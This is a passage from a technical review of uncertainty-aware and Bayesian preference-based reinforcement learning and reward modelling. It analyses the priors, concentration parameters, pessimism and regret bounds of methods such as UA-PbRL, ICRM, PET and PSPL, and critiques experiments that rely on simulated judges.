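When opponents are not average, the MAP reward is also less accurate. The earlier trajectory, whose true reward is 1, won 27 of 100 comparisons, all against opponents of reward 2. With a uniform prior and the opponents' rewards held at 2, its MAP reward is 0.98. Counting the same comparisons in the prior gives α = 28 and β = 74, as though the trajectory had lost most of its comparisons against *average* opponents, and the MAP reward drops to −0.23. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because the prior grows as fast as the data instead of losing influence as an ordinary prior does.

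Estimating a prior from the same data is nevertheless an accepted practice called empirical Bayes. A statistician might fit one α and one β to the records of 1,000 trajectories and use them as the prior for each, so that any one trajectory barely affects its own prior. UA-PbRL gives every trajectory its own α and β, so the amount of double use depends on the network. If the network memorises individual records, its output is close to the counted version. The objection mostly does not apply if the network generalises from many other trajectories, because a trajectory's own answers then hardly affect its prior. Randomly assigning half the comparisons to the Beta network and half to the likelihood would prevent double use in either case, but the Beta network would still not account for the strength of opponents.

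### What the learned variance measures

The iteration turns a random starting reward into a MAP reward, which is a single number, so it is unclear what information it provides for training the reward network's standard deviation.

Write m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the trajectory reward r⁰ that the network implies. If the iteration converges fully, every draw has the same target r*, and the average loss is

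E[(r* − r⁰)²] = (r* − m)² + s².

The loss is lowest when m = r* and s = 0. A network that predicted a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.74 for the trajectory with three wins in four would have a loss of 0.55, and it could reduce the loss to zero by lowering the standard deviation to zero.

Xu and colleagues answer this question in an appendix. They draw several starting rewards for each trajectory and stop after a fixed number of iterations, so the targets still differ slightly. They regard these targets as "multiple distinct points within the underlying posterior", whose variance informs s. They argue that larger α and β give the initial belief more weight in the iteration, so the targets vary less for trajectories with more evidence.

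The argument fails for the loss that they use. Suppose that K rounds leave a fraction c of the initial error, so rᴷ = r* + c(r⁰ − r*). The loss becomes

(1 − c)² [(r* − m)² + s²],

which is still lowest at s = 0. Stopping early shrinks the loss without moving its minimum. The opponents' rewards are also random draws, and they can add variance to the target, but this doesn't help either. The network's own draw is independent of theirs, so a larger s only adds to the squared error.

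The spread of the targets is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. The update depends on the ratio W/L. If we multiply α, β and all the comparison counts by 100, W and L also grow by a factor of 100, so every round gives the same rewards as before. The posterior becomes about ten times narrower, but the targets and their variance do not change. If all opponents have reward 0, the iteration reaches the MAP reward in one round from any starting point, so the targets have zero variance regardless of the number of comparisons.

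The trained networks in the gridworlds did have larger standard deviations in the risky regions, which the minimum of the loss cannot explain. Unfinished training is a plausible explanation. The loss pushes s towards zero everywhere, and it does so more often for states that appear in many training segments. When training stops, s is still closer to its initial value in rarely visited states. Dropout, which the reward network also uses, may contribute. If this explanation is right, s does reflect how often a state appears in the data, but it also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. It may then be useful in practice as an indicator of rarity, but it is not the posterior's standard deviation.

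A better target is available at almost no cost. For one trajectory with its opponents' rewards held fixed, the Laplace approximation gives a variance of

1 / [(α + β) σ(r)σ(−r) + Σⱼ nⱼ σ(r − rⱼ)σ(rⱼ − r)],

where nⱼ = wⱼ + lⱼ, and the iteration already computes all the sigmoids in it. For three wins in four against average opponents, used once, the standard deviation is 0.87, compared with the exact 0.96. Training s to match this would connect it to the number of comparisons, although the formula leaves out uncertainty about the opponents.

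Drawing a fresh reward at every step also understates the risk of a long path through unfamiliar states, because independent errors largely cancel out. In a region that people have rarely judged, the errors in the step rewards are likely to be similar, so they add up instead. If each of 100 step rewards has a standard deviation of 0.08, their undiscounted total has a standard deviation of 0.8 with independent errors and 8 with one shared error.

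The descriptions of the method also differ on the source of the uncertainty. The 2025 version attributes it to having too few comparisons. An earlier workshop paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), presented the same combination of a MAP objective, an informative prior and a reward distribution, but attributed the uncertainty to people's diverse backgrounds. More comparisons would not remove uncertainty from that source.

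### Diff-UAPA and successive groups of users

*Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is also motivated by disagreement between people. A diffusion policy generates a robot's actions by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The paper's method, Diff-UAPA, adjusts such a policy directly, without a reward function. It assumes that people prefer the segment with less regret, where regret is how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. It replaces maximum likelihood with a MAP objective that uses an informative Beta prior.

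Without a reward network, there is no learned variance that could shrink to zero. But the policy also gets no distribution over rewards for avoiding risk, so the Beta prior can only change how strongly the policy responds to the answers.

Diff-UAPA learns online, from one user group after another, so earlier groups could supply a legitimate prior. No answer would count twice if α and β came only from earlier groups and the likelihood only from the newest one. However, adding up counts assumes that all groups share one win probability. Suppose the first group prefers a segment to an average one in 90 of 100 comparisons, and the next group does so in 10 of 100. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the pooled posterior is Beta(101, 101), with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.035, so it puts almost no probability near either group's observed rate of 0.9 or 0.1.

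Miao and colleagues want to limit the influence of inconsistent preferences across groups. A strong prior does this because each new group changes the policy less. But it treats a group that answers carelessly the same as a group with different tastes, and it favours whichever group came first if the policy adapts less and less as counts accumulate.

### A Beta distribution for each pair of responses

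ICRM predicts a Beta distribution for a pair of responses rather than for a single trajectory, so φ is now the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Because the input includes the opponent, ICRM does not require the assumption that opponents are average.

Hong and colleagues designed the method to let users change a reward model's preferences without retraining it. The model's input starts with N demonstrations, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, followed by the prompt and response to be scored. In one example, the chosen response refuses to explain bomb-making and the rejected one complies. For each training pair, they used between 1 and 16 demonstrations from the same dataset, assuming that each dataset follows one consistent standard.

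For each response, the language model outputs a utility u, which plays the role of the reward, and an evidence score s. For a pair with utilities u₁ and u₂ and evidence scores s₁ and s₂, the Beta distribution has

mean μ = σ(u₁ − u₂) and concentration κ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1,

where softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x)) keeps each contribution positive. Then α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. The mean is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and κ is meant to show how much evidence supports it.

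If people chose the first response, the loss is

−E[log φ] + λ KL,

where KL is again the divergence from a prior Beta(α₀, β₀), which is uniform in all their experiments. The first term alone would always favour a larger κ. At a mean of 2/3 it is 0.500 with κ = 3 and 0.414 with κ = 30, and it approaches −log(2/3) = 0.405 as κ grows. It also falls as μ approaches 1. Only the penalty keeps the two finite.

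### Deriving the best mean and concentration

Let q be the density of the predicted Beta and p that of the prior. The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p) over q, so both terms of the loss are averages over the same distribution and we can combine them:

loss = λ E[log(q(φ) / (p(φ) φ^(1/λ)))].

Multiplying the prior by φ^(1/λ) raises its first exponent by 1/λ. The result is the density of Beta(α₀ + 1/λ, β₀), apart from a constant factor. The loss is therefore λ times the KL divergence between the predicted Beta and this distribution, plus a constant. It is lowest when the two are equal, so the best prediction is

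Beta(α₀ + 1/λ, β₀).

One answer counts as 1/λ wins. With a uniform prior and λ = 1, the posterior is Beta(2, 1), which is the correct update. With the same prior and λ = 0.1, the posterior is Beta(11, 1), as if there had been ten wins in ten comparisons.

The best difference in utility is log((α₀ + 1/λ)/β₀), which is log(1 + 1/λ) for a uniform prior. This caps the difference at log 2, about 0.69, when λ = 1, and at log 11, about 2.40, when λ = 0.1. Hong and colleagues divide the chosen λ by the number of demonstrations, N, so the cap rises to log(1 + N/λ).

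| Chosen λ | Demonstrations | Best κ | Best mean | Best difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 16 | 18 | 0.944 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 12 | 0.917 | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 162 | 0.994 | 5.08 |

Their training curves move in the direction that the formula predicts, with higher means and concentrations later in training for smaller λ.

The penalty also affects training before the optimum is reached. Hong and colleagues show that, for a mean close to 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the utility difference is about λβ₀/((1 − μ)κ). This is positive and grows without limit as μ approaches 1, so training pushes the difference back down. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not do this. The derivative with respect to κ is negative near μ = 1, so training can also reduce the penalty by raising κ, which moves β = (1 − μ)κ away from zero.

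The effect on the mean is again label smoothing. With λ = 0.1 and one demonstration, the best mean is the same as after an ordinary update from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, but ICRM's concentration is 12 instead of 1.2. Reducing the weight on a uniform prior is equivalent to choosing a weaker prior and then multiplying all the counts, both observed and prior, by 1/λ.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the finite optimum guarantees protection against over-optimisation of the reward model, by which they mean preference probabilities that converge to 1. The theorem does exclude this for a pair in the training data whose μ and κ can take any values. But over-optimisation usually means that a policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Such responses tend to be unlike those in the training data, and the theorem does not limit their utilities. Even among familiar responses, utility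 differences add up, so two successive gaps of log 11 give a predicted probability of 0.992 that the highest-rated of the three responses is preferred to the lowest. The finite optimum removes one cause of extreme rewards, which is useful but much weaker than protection against over-optimisation in the usual sense.

### A concentration that does not count answers

The best κ for a single answer is α₀ + β₀ + 1/λ, and every term in this sum is a choice made before training. More answers do not change it. Suppose that 1,000 people have judged the same pair and 750 of them preferred the first response. Averaging the loss over their answers, with a uniform prior and a fixed weight, gives a best prediction of

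Beta(1 + 0.75/λ, 1 + 0.25/λ).

For λ = 0.1, this is Beta(8.5, 3.5), with κ = 12, whereas the correct posterior is Beta(751, 251), with κ = 1,002. A pair with only one answer also gets κ = 12 because, as in UA-PbRL's Beta network, each additional answer also adds another penalty.

The same calculation applies to pairs that the network cannot tell apart, and so to its ignorance in general. The network predicts the distribution before seeing the answer, although Hong and colleagues define it as the posterior after the answer. If similar-looking pairs go one way 75% of the time, the network moves its mean towards 0.75 and keeps the same κ. Disagreement among people and the network's inability to predict them therefore both affect the mean, and κ does not distinguish them. If κ does vary between pairs with the same number of demonstrations, this comes from imperfect fitting or from how the network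 generalises, since varying κ does not reduce the loss.

Dividing λ by the number of demonstrations, N, makes the best κ equal to 2 + N/λ, so each extra demonstration adds as much concentration as 1/λ direct answers about the pair. But Hong and colleagues point out that demonstrations from other prompts are evidence about a shared standard, not repeated observations of this pair. Sixteen demonstrations about refusing dangerous requests may reveal little about which of two poems is better. The formula gives the same κ regardless of whether the demonstrations are relevant or agree with one another.

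Like a learning rate, λ can be tuned on held-out answers to get the mean right, because those answers can show whether predictions of 90% come true 90% of the time. But they can't show whether κ is right when each pair has only one answer. The probability of a single answer is the mean of φ, whatever the concentration, so Beta(1.5, 1.5) and Beta(6, 6) predict it equally well.

Two independent answers per pair would make κ testable. If φ has mean μ and concentration κ, they agree with probability

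1 − 2μ(1 − μ)κ/(κ + 1).

For pairs with a mean of 0.5, the expected rate of agreement between two judgements is 62.5% with κ = 3 and 53.8% with κ = 12. Measuring how often people agree on many such pairs would therefore show which concentration is more accurate. This requires only a modest set of repeated judgements, and the result could also guide the choice of λ.

In ICRM, κ does not affect which of two responses the model predicts people will prefer. The evidence scores matter only when Hong and colleagues use the reward model to train a policy. They then reward each response with softplus(s) × u, which they describe as a heuristic, to give utility more weight where the evidence is stronger.

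At the optimum, softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) is the same for all pairs with the same N. If softplus(s) is also the same for every response, multiplying utility by evidence only scales the utility by a constant, and the evidence scores contribute nothing. If the scores vary, the ranking of the products can depend on the unknown constant in the rewards. For example, if response A has utility 2 and evidence 1, and response B has utility 1 and evidence 3, the products are 2 and 3, so B gets the higher reward. Subtracting 3 from both utilities changes none of the predicted preferences, but the products become −1 and −6, so A gets the higher reward. Comparisons cannot determine which version is right. Subtracting the average utility of the responses to the same prompt before multiplying would at least remove the arbitrary constant.

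## What theory guarantees for policies trained on the posterior

A posterior over rewards gives each policy a range of possible values, but a training algorithm maximises a single number. One option is the posterior mean, which averages the policy's value over reward functions, weighted by their posterior probability. A more cautious option, called pessimism, is to use a lower bound, such as the 10th percentile of the policy's possible values. A third is CVaR at 10%, the policy's average value over the worst tenth of the posterior.

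### A choice on which the rules disagree

Suppose one trajectory has won 30 of 40 comparisons and another has won all five of its comparisons, always against average opponents. With Beta(1, 1) priors, the posteriors of their rewards have these values:

| Record | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wins in 40 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 wins in 5 | 2.28 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

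The posterior mean strongly favours the rarely compared trajectory, while CVaR favours the well-tested one. Ranking by a low percentile is also pessimistic, but the result depends on the percentile used. The 10th favours the rarely compared trajectory, and the 5th favours the well-tested one. A percentile ignores how bad the outcomes below it are, whereas CVaR averages them.

If the prior and the link function are right and the goal is the highest expected reward, the policy should maximize the posterior mean reward. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function, and the posterior's width doesn't affect which policy is best. Choosing a more cautious policy requires another reason, such as doubt about the prior or a bad outcome whose harm would exceed the benefit of a good one.

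CVaR at 10% addresses doubt about the prior because it equals the lowest average return that reweighting the posterior can produce when no reward function's probability rises by more than a factor of ten. It does not protect against reward functions that the posterior rules out. UA-PbRL applies CVaR to returns from a random environment with newly sampled rewards, so the worst 10% of returns reflect both chance and uncertainty about the reward function.

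A lower bound on each trajectory's reward can be much more pessimistic than a lower bound on the whole policy's value. If a policy produces 100 trajectories equally often, and their rewards have independent posteriors with standard deviation 1, the policy's value has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the estimated value by 2 when applied to each trajectory's reward, but by only 0.2 when applied to the policy's value.

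### Coverage and a bound for fixed comparisons

Coverage means how well the data include what a good policy would do. Ren and Xie measure it for a policy π by

C(π) = the largest value of d(π) / d(μ) over all steps, states and actions.

Here d(π) is the probability that π reaches a given state and takes a given action at a given step, and d(μ) is the same probability for μ, the policy that produced the data. If a good policy π always goes through a certain door at step 3, and μ does so in one of every 50 trajectories, C(π) is at least 50. If μ never does so, C(π) is infinite.

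Their 2026 theorem bounds how far a policy trained on a fixed set of trajectory comparisons can fall short of the best one:

J(π\*) − J(π̄) ≤ Õ( √(1 + 1/m) × [H²√(C/n) + √(cHC/n)] ).

- J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy, π\* is the best policy in the class that the algorithm searches, and π̄ is the policy that it returns.
- H is the number of steps in a trajectory, each with a reward between 0 and 1.
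- n is the number of comparisons. Each has one answer and involves two trajectories that μ generated independently.
- C is the coverage coefficient C(π\*).
- m and c are constants that depend only on H and on the noise scale k in the choice probability σ(k(r(τᵢ) − r(τⱼ))).
- Õ hides fixed constants and logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions.

The bound holds with high probability if the candidates include the true reward function, the value model is flexible enough, and training runs for at least n rounds. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. A good policy with 50 times worse coverage needs 50 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

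The algorithm behind the theorem is pessimistic but does not use a posterior. In each round, it searches for a reward function and a value function that fit the data but make the current policy look as poor as possible relative to the recorded behaviour. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still have high values.

The part of the proof that concerns rewards has three steps. Let g(τ) be the error in the estimated reward of trajectory τ.

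1. The expected preference loss exceeds its minimum by at least 2m × Var(g), where the variance is over trajectories from μ. A good fit therefore implies small errors in reward differences.
2. The average of g under a policy π differs from its average under μ by at most √(H × C(π) × Var(g)). Coverage thus carries accuracy over from the data to the policy.
3. The excess loss of the fitted reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

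The unknown constant in the rewards does not affect a variance.

The constant m is k²/2 times the slope of the sigmoid at the largest possible reward gap, kH. At k = 1, the factor √(1 + 1/m) is about 210 for 10 steps and 31,000 for 20. It grows exponentially with the number of steps because comparisons between trajectories with very different rewards provide so little information. Even at its smallest, when k is about 2.4/H, the factor is about 2.1H, so the bound grows as H³ rather than H².

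Part of this growth seems to come from the proof, which gives the preference loss and the value function's errors the same weight. With separate weights, the same argument would apply the factor only to the second term, leaving H²√(C/n) as the first. The second term would still grow exponentially at a fixed k. Ren and Xie's matching lower bound is for numerical scores of trajectories, so it does not settle whether the error must be this large when learning from comparisons.

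The bound is more useful for understanding scaling than for choosing a dataset size. With H = 10, C = 2, k = 1 and all hidden factors set to 1, its first term falls below 1 only after about 900 million comparisons. The bound also assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that when a trajectory has reward 1 only if every step succeeds, an offline method may need on the order of 2^H scored trajectories, even with C no greater than 2.

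### Why a posterior cannot replace missing coverage

Suppose every recorded trajectory goes through the left of two doors, and the comparisons establish that its reward is −1. They contain no information about the right door, so with an independent Beta(1, 1) prior its reward still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.81. The posterior mean is higher for the right door, while CVaR and the 10th percentile are higher for the left. Choosing the left door yields 4 less than choosing the right if the right door's true reward is 3, and 4 more if it is −5. The dataset is the same in both cases, so no rule can choose correctly in both. A prior that links the doors would narrow the posterior, but the extra information would come from the prior.

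Pessimism offers a more limited guarantee. Ren and Xie's proof holds for any comparison policy π, with C(π) in place of C(π\*). The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if they do not cover the best policy well.

The comparisons also need coverage. The earlier example had no comparisons between the skilled operator's recordings and the random agent's. If the two visit different states, the operator's policy has an excellent C of 2, but the data don't determine the reward gap between the two groups. Ren and Xie's theorem excludes this case by requiring both trajectories in a pair to be drawn independently from μ.

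### Training a pessimistic reward model without a posterior

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply pessimism to language models. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

V(π) − V(π_ref) + b × L.

V is the average reward that the model gives to a policy's responses, and L is the total cross-entropy loss on the comparisons. The reference policy π_ref usually imitates the responses in the dataset. The policy π generates several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. In each round, PET generates responses this way and lowers their rewards relative to those of the reference responses, while the loss keeps the rewards consistent with the comparisons. Without the reference, the model could appear more pessimistic by subtracting a constant from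 every reward, which would not change any prediction.

The weight b controls how pessimistic the model becomes. Suppose a policy always gives one response, which has w wins and l losses against average responses of reward 0. The reward r that minimises r + bL satisfies

σ(r) = (w − 1/b) / (w + l),

which is the maximum likelihood estimate after changing 1/b wins into losses. With 1/b = 2, a record of 5–0 becomes 3–2, and the reward falls from infinity to 0.41. A record of 30–10 becomes 28–12, and the reward falls only from 1.10 to 0.85. The adjustment therefore responds to the number of comparisons, even though nobody has computed a posterior.

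If the policy can choose either response, PET lowers whichever has the higher reward until they tie at 1.01. Maximising this reward then no longer favours the response with less evidence. A response with fewer than 1/b wins has no best reward on its own, since lowering its reward always reduces the objective. In practice, the network and the length of training have to limit how far the reward falls.

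A fixed b changes the same number of wins whatever the size of the record, so the adjustment becomes much smaller than the sampling error as the record grows. In Ren and Xie's proof, the weight on each comparison shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of changed wins grows as √n, as in an ordinary confidence bound. The best weight in their proof also depends on C(π\*), which nobody knows in practice.

Xu, Kang and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring response under the PET reward works about as well as using any other reward model, provided that the dataset covers the other model's policy. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, PET raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%, though the human summaries still won more often. A policy they trained on the PET reward by reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, moved far from the dataset's responses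 but generally matched or beat DPO and two other methods. This is decent evidence that a KL penalty is not the only way to prevent over-optimisation.

### Guarantees that average over the prior

The guarantees for PET and for Ren and Xie's algorithm are worst-case, since they apply to every reward function that satisfies their assumptions. A Bayesian guarantee averages over reward functions, weighted by their prior probability, so an average shortfall of 0.1 is compatible with a shortfall of 10 for one reward function in a hundred. A Bayesian guarantee is also of little use if the prior gives the true reward function far too low a probability.

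Many Bayesian guarantees concern posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one reward function from the posterior and follows the best policy for that function. Given the data, the drawn and true reward functions have the same distribution, so the policy's value under the drawn function equals, on average, the best policy's value under the true one. The average shortfall from the best policy is therefore the average difference between the chosen policy's values under the drawn and true functions, and running the policy provides data that reduce this difference.

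In the earlier choice, posterior sampling would pick the trajectory that won all five of its comparisons 82% of the time, and the well-tested one otherwise. Each pick adds evidence if people can judge more trajectories, but with a closed dataset the random draw adds risk without providing any new information.

### PSPL

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, combine offline comparisons with posterior sampling in an algorithm called PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning). It works as follows:

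1. Start with a Gaussian prior on the weights θ of a linear reward and Dirichlet priors on the environment's transition probabilities. (A Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to more than two outcomes.)
2. Update both priors with the offline comparisons and trajectories.
3. Draw two reward functions and two sets of transition probabilities from the posterior, and compute the best policy for each pair.
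4. Run each policy once, ask the judge which trajectory is better, and update the posterior.
5. After T such episodes, return the policy that is best for the MAP estimates.

While the posterior is wide, the two policies often differ, so their comparison is informative. As it narrows, they become more alike.

PSPL describes the judge's competence with the noise scale k and a parameter λ for how well the judge knows the true reward. The judge scores trajectories with weights ϑ, which equal θ plus independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1/λ. Collecting more answers averages out the noise in individual answers but not the errors in ϑ, because the same ϑ affects every answer.

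For example, suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, each with its own weight, and λ = 2. Then ϑ has a 24% chance of ranking them in the wrong order. If it does, even unlimited answers from this judge would only make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking.

### The regret bound for PSPL

Simple regret is how far the final policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. Agnihotri and colleagues bound it with high probability by roughly √(δS²AH³/T), leaving out logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps, and δ is a bound on the probability that a policy estimated from the offline data is not optimal. This policy picks the action that appears more often in preferred trajectories than in rejected ones by the largest margin. With N offline comparisons and a judge whose error rate is at most ε,

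δ = 2 exp(−N(1 + ε)²) + exp(−N(1 − ε)³/4).

The bound contains no measure of coverage. With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, δ is about one in 80 million, whether the environment has ten states or ten million. But 100 comparisons include only 200 trajectories, which isn't enough to identify the best action in millions of states. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that poor coverage raises the error bound ε, but their formula for ε does not include how often each state appears in the data.

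The formula for ε also appears to have a sign error. The derivation starts with a term that makes mistakes more likely when ϑ is far from θ, but this term has the opposite sign in the final formula. The table compares the two versions for N = 1,000, k = 5, a smallest reward gap of 0.5, two weights, and features of total size at most 1.

| λ | Printed error bound | With the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|
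| 1 | 0.001 | above 1 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.604 |
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.101 |

In the printed version, a judge who knows less has a lower error bound.

The most serious problem is that the proof ignores errors in the reward. It bounds the difference between expected and actual value by the error in the transition probabilities alone, although the sampled reward function also differs from the true one. The theorem therefore implies that regret approaches zero as T grows, even if the judge's weights are mistaken. The two-action example contradicts this, because PSPL keeps asking the same judge. The algorithm may still work well despite these problems with the theorem.

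### Experiments with PSPL

The practical version of PSPL repeatedly refits the MAP estimate to a random subset of the comparisons with a perturbed prior, and treats each result as a posterior sample. It keeps each offline comparison with probability 0.6 and each online one with probability 0.75. With many comparisons, keeping each with probability p makes the spread of the samples √((1 − p)/p) times the correct posterior spread. This is 82% of the correct spread for p = 0.6 and 58% for p = 0.75. The spread would be correct at p = 0.5.

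Agnihotri and colleagues tested this version with simulated judges in two small environments, RiverSwim and MountainCar. Over five runs, regret fell as k, λ or the number of offline comparisons rose. PSPL had lower regret than two earlier algorithms, LPbRL and Dueling Posterior Sampling. The comparison with Dueling Posterior Sampling is fairer because LPbRL received no offline data. PSPL still had lower regret than both when it assumed the wrong k or λ. This is reassuring because nobody can estimate λ well from one judge in one environment. The judge has only one set of mistaken weights, and the learner never sees the true ones.

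In another experiment, PSPL started from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of over 500,000 human comparisons between generated images. PSPL's final images had a higher weighted average score from two automatic quality models than those from Dueling Posterior Sampling. People did not judge the final images, so this result depends on how well the two models represent human taste.

### warmPref-PS and the need for online data

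An earlier algorithm from the same group, warmPref-PS, addresses the linear bandit, a simpler problem in which actions don't lead to new states. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, describes it as combining offline preferences from judges of varying competence with online learning. It uses the same two competence parameters as PSPL but learns online from numerical rewards. Unlike further comparisons by the same judge, these rewards can correct the judge's mistaken weights.

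The analysis of warmPref-PS concerns cumulative Bayesian regret, the total shortfall over all online rounds averaged over the prior. The PSPL paper includes a related bandit result that first discards every action that appears in the offline data but never wins. It bounds simple regret by roughly √(A/T) for a fixed offline dataset. However, it uses the same formulas for δ and ε, so the objections about coverage and the sign also apply.

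*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which even a small offline dataset from a mediocre judge significantly reduced regret. The paper had no earlier method to compare against that combined offline preferences with online rewards. This is good evidence that offline preferences can speed up online learning, but it does not show how good a policy would be without the online rounds.

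Both algorithms need online data because posterior sampling relies on finding out when a draw was too optimistic. Agnihotri and colleagues also compared PSPL with DPO and a related method, IPO, both trained only on offline data. They concluded that online learning is necessary to find the best policy. PSPL had more data, so the comparison shows the value of further judgements rather than a weakness of DPO or IPO.

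With a closed dataset, T is zero and PSPL's regret bound is undefined. The algorithm would return the policy that is best for the MAP estimates, which does not depend on the posterior's width.

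## Experiments with simulated preferences

Most experiments on whether a posterior improves a policy trained on a closed dataset use simulated judges. A program answers the comparisons using the true reward of every recorded segment, which is hidden from the learner. Researchers can then measure the errors in the learned reward and score the policy by the true one, which is impossible with a human judge. Simulated answers also cost nothing, so researchers can repeat an experiment with new random seeds, or change the judge's error rate and keep everything else the same.

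A simulated judge can follow any rule, and the rule limits what we can conclude from a test. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from simulated answers on some tasks and human answers on others, then labels extra comparisons with its own reward model.

| Test | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, gridworlds and mazes | A segment from the risky route wins with probability 0.6 |
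| Xu and colleagues, Ant and Swimmer | The higher true reward wins if the gap exceeds 10, otherwise the segment with more risky steps |
| Shin and colleagues | The higher true reward always wins |
| Zhou and Biyik | Bradley–Terry choices based on true rewards, about 5–15% of them mistaken |
| Liu and colleagues, robot hand | True rewards |
| Liu and colleagues, running and hopping robots | Crowd workers |

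### Learned rewards in the gridworlds

In the gridworlds used to test UA-PbRL, the true reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, but the labels ignore it, so the labelling rule determines what a reward model should learn. If a risky segment beats a safe one 60% of the time, the sigmoid link implies a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or 0.051 for each of the eight steps. Xu and colleagues drew 5,000 comparisons per gridworld. In the first, UA-PbRL gave steps on the safe route a mean reward of about −0.052 and most steps in the risky region a mean close to 0, so it recovered the per-step gap almost exactly. In the other two, the gap was roughly 0.07 and 0.045.

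The standard deviations in the first gridworld were about 0.002 per step on the safe route and 0.08 in the risky region. Because UA-PbRL draws each step's reward independently, these imply 0.006 and 0.23 for a whole segment. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, a segment that has won three of five comparisons against average opponents has a posterior standard deviation of 0.82. For the most frequently compared segment in this gridworld, with 1,277 comparisons, it is about 0.06. UA-PbRL's values are therefore in the right order, but both are several times too small. This benchmark is rough because it treats every segment separately, and evidence shared between overlapping segments would narrow the posterior.

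### Risky mazes

Xu and colleagues moved the same three layouts to a continuous maze, PointMaze, where a ball has 600 steps to reach a goal and random noise disturbs its movement in the risky region. They drew 2,000 comparisons of 100-step segments and labelled them by the same 60% rule. They trained each method with four random seeds and ran the resulting policies for 100 episodes. A violation is a step inside the risky region, and the "worst tenth" is the average over the ten worst episodes (CVaR at 10%).

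The table compares UA-PbRL with a maximum likelihood reward model and a five-member ensemble that has a risk-averse objective. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Maze | Method | Mean reward | Worst tenth | Mean violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximum likelihood | 30.8 ± 27.4 | −60.0 ± 0.0 | 272.7 ± 20.2 |
| 1 | Risk-averse ensemble | 25.0 ± 4.1 | −60.0 ± 0.0 | 172.3 ± 19.7 |
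| 1 | UA-PbRL | 32.6 ± 33.5 | −16.6 ± 58.9 | 86.1 ± 86.4 |
| 2 | Maximum likelihood | 63.2 ± 5.0 | 42.3 ± 16.7 | 121.2 ± 5.9 |
| 2 | Risk-averse ensemble | 65.8 ± 5.2 | 48.3 ± 8.0 | 98.0 ± 16.1 |
| 2 | UA-PbRL | 65.4 ± 11.2 | 53.1 ± 10.5 | 5.2 ± 7.3 |
| 3 | Maximum likelihood | 64.2 ± 11.9 | 22.7 ± 51.7 | 71.1 ± 71.7 |
| 3 | Risk-averse ensemble | 67.7 ± 11.0 | 19.2 ± 68.5 | 53.7 ± 47.0 |
| 3 | UA-PbRL | 70.3 ± 15.4 | 48.9 ± 55.1 | 27.7 ± 33.1 |

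The drop in violations in the second maze is far too large to be due to chance. The result in the first maze is much less clear, because the standard deviation of UA-PbRL's violations is as large as their mean. Two seeds with no violations and two with 172 each, the ensemble's average, would give the same mean and standard deviation. In the third maze, the difference between UA-PbRL and the ensemble is smaller than its standard error.

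The evidence on rewards is weaker. UA-PbRL had the best worst-tenth reward in every maze, but its leads over the runner-up, 13.7, 4.8 and 7.1 points, were all smaller than the standard error of the difference. In the first maze, the runner-up was a further baseline that trains the policy directly on comparisons, and it had a higher mean reward than UA-PbRL, at 47.6. In the third maze, the runner-up was another baseline, an ensemble without risk aversion.

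The labels also conflict with the measure of success. The simulated judge prefers the risky route, but Xu and colleagues count every step on it as a violation. A policy that copied the safe recordings and ignored the comparisons would have hardly any violations. Xu and colleagues don't include this baseline, although Shin and colleagues had shown that offline algorithms can do well with constant rewards.

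### Ant and Swimmer

The two robot tasks are harder control problems. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and Swimmer is a chain of three segments with two motors. Each has to reach a goal on the far side of a circular region where noise disturbs its movement. The reward at each step is a tenth of the speed minus the distance to the goal. Xu and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from an agent trained for the highest average reward and 100 from an agent trained for the best worst-case reward, then drew 5,000 comparisons of 100-step segments.

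Here the labels depend mostly on the true reward. A gap of 10 over 100 steps is only 0.1 per step, and Ant starts 8.5 units from its goal, so the preference for risky steps decides only pairs with similar true rewards. But the rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose segments A, B and C have true rewards of −316, −308 and −300, and 30, 20 and 10 risky steps. A beats B and B beats C because each gap is only 8, so the riskier segment wins. C beats A because the gap is 16, so the segment with the higher true reward wins. No reward function can reproduce all three labels, and because the rule gives them every time, they don't average out as random errors would.

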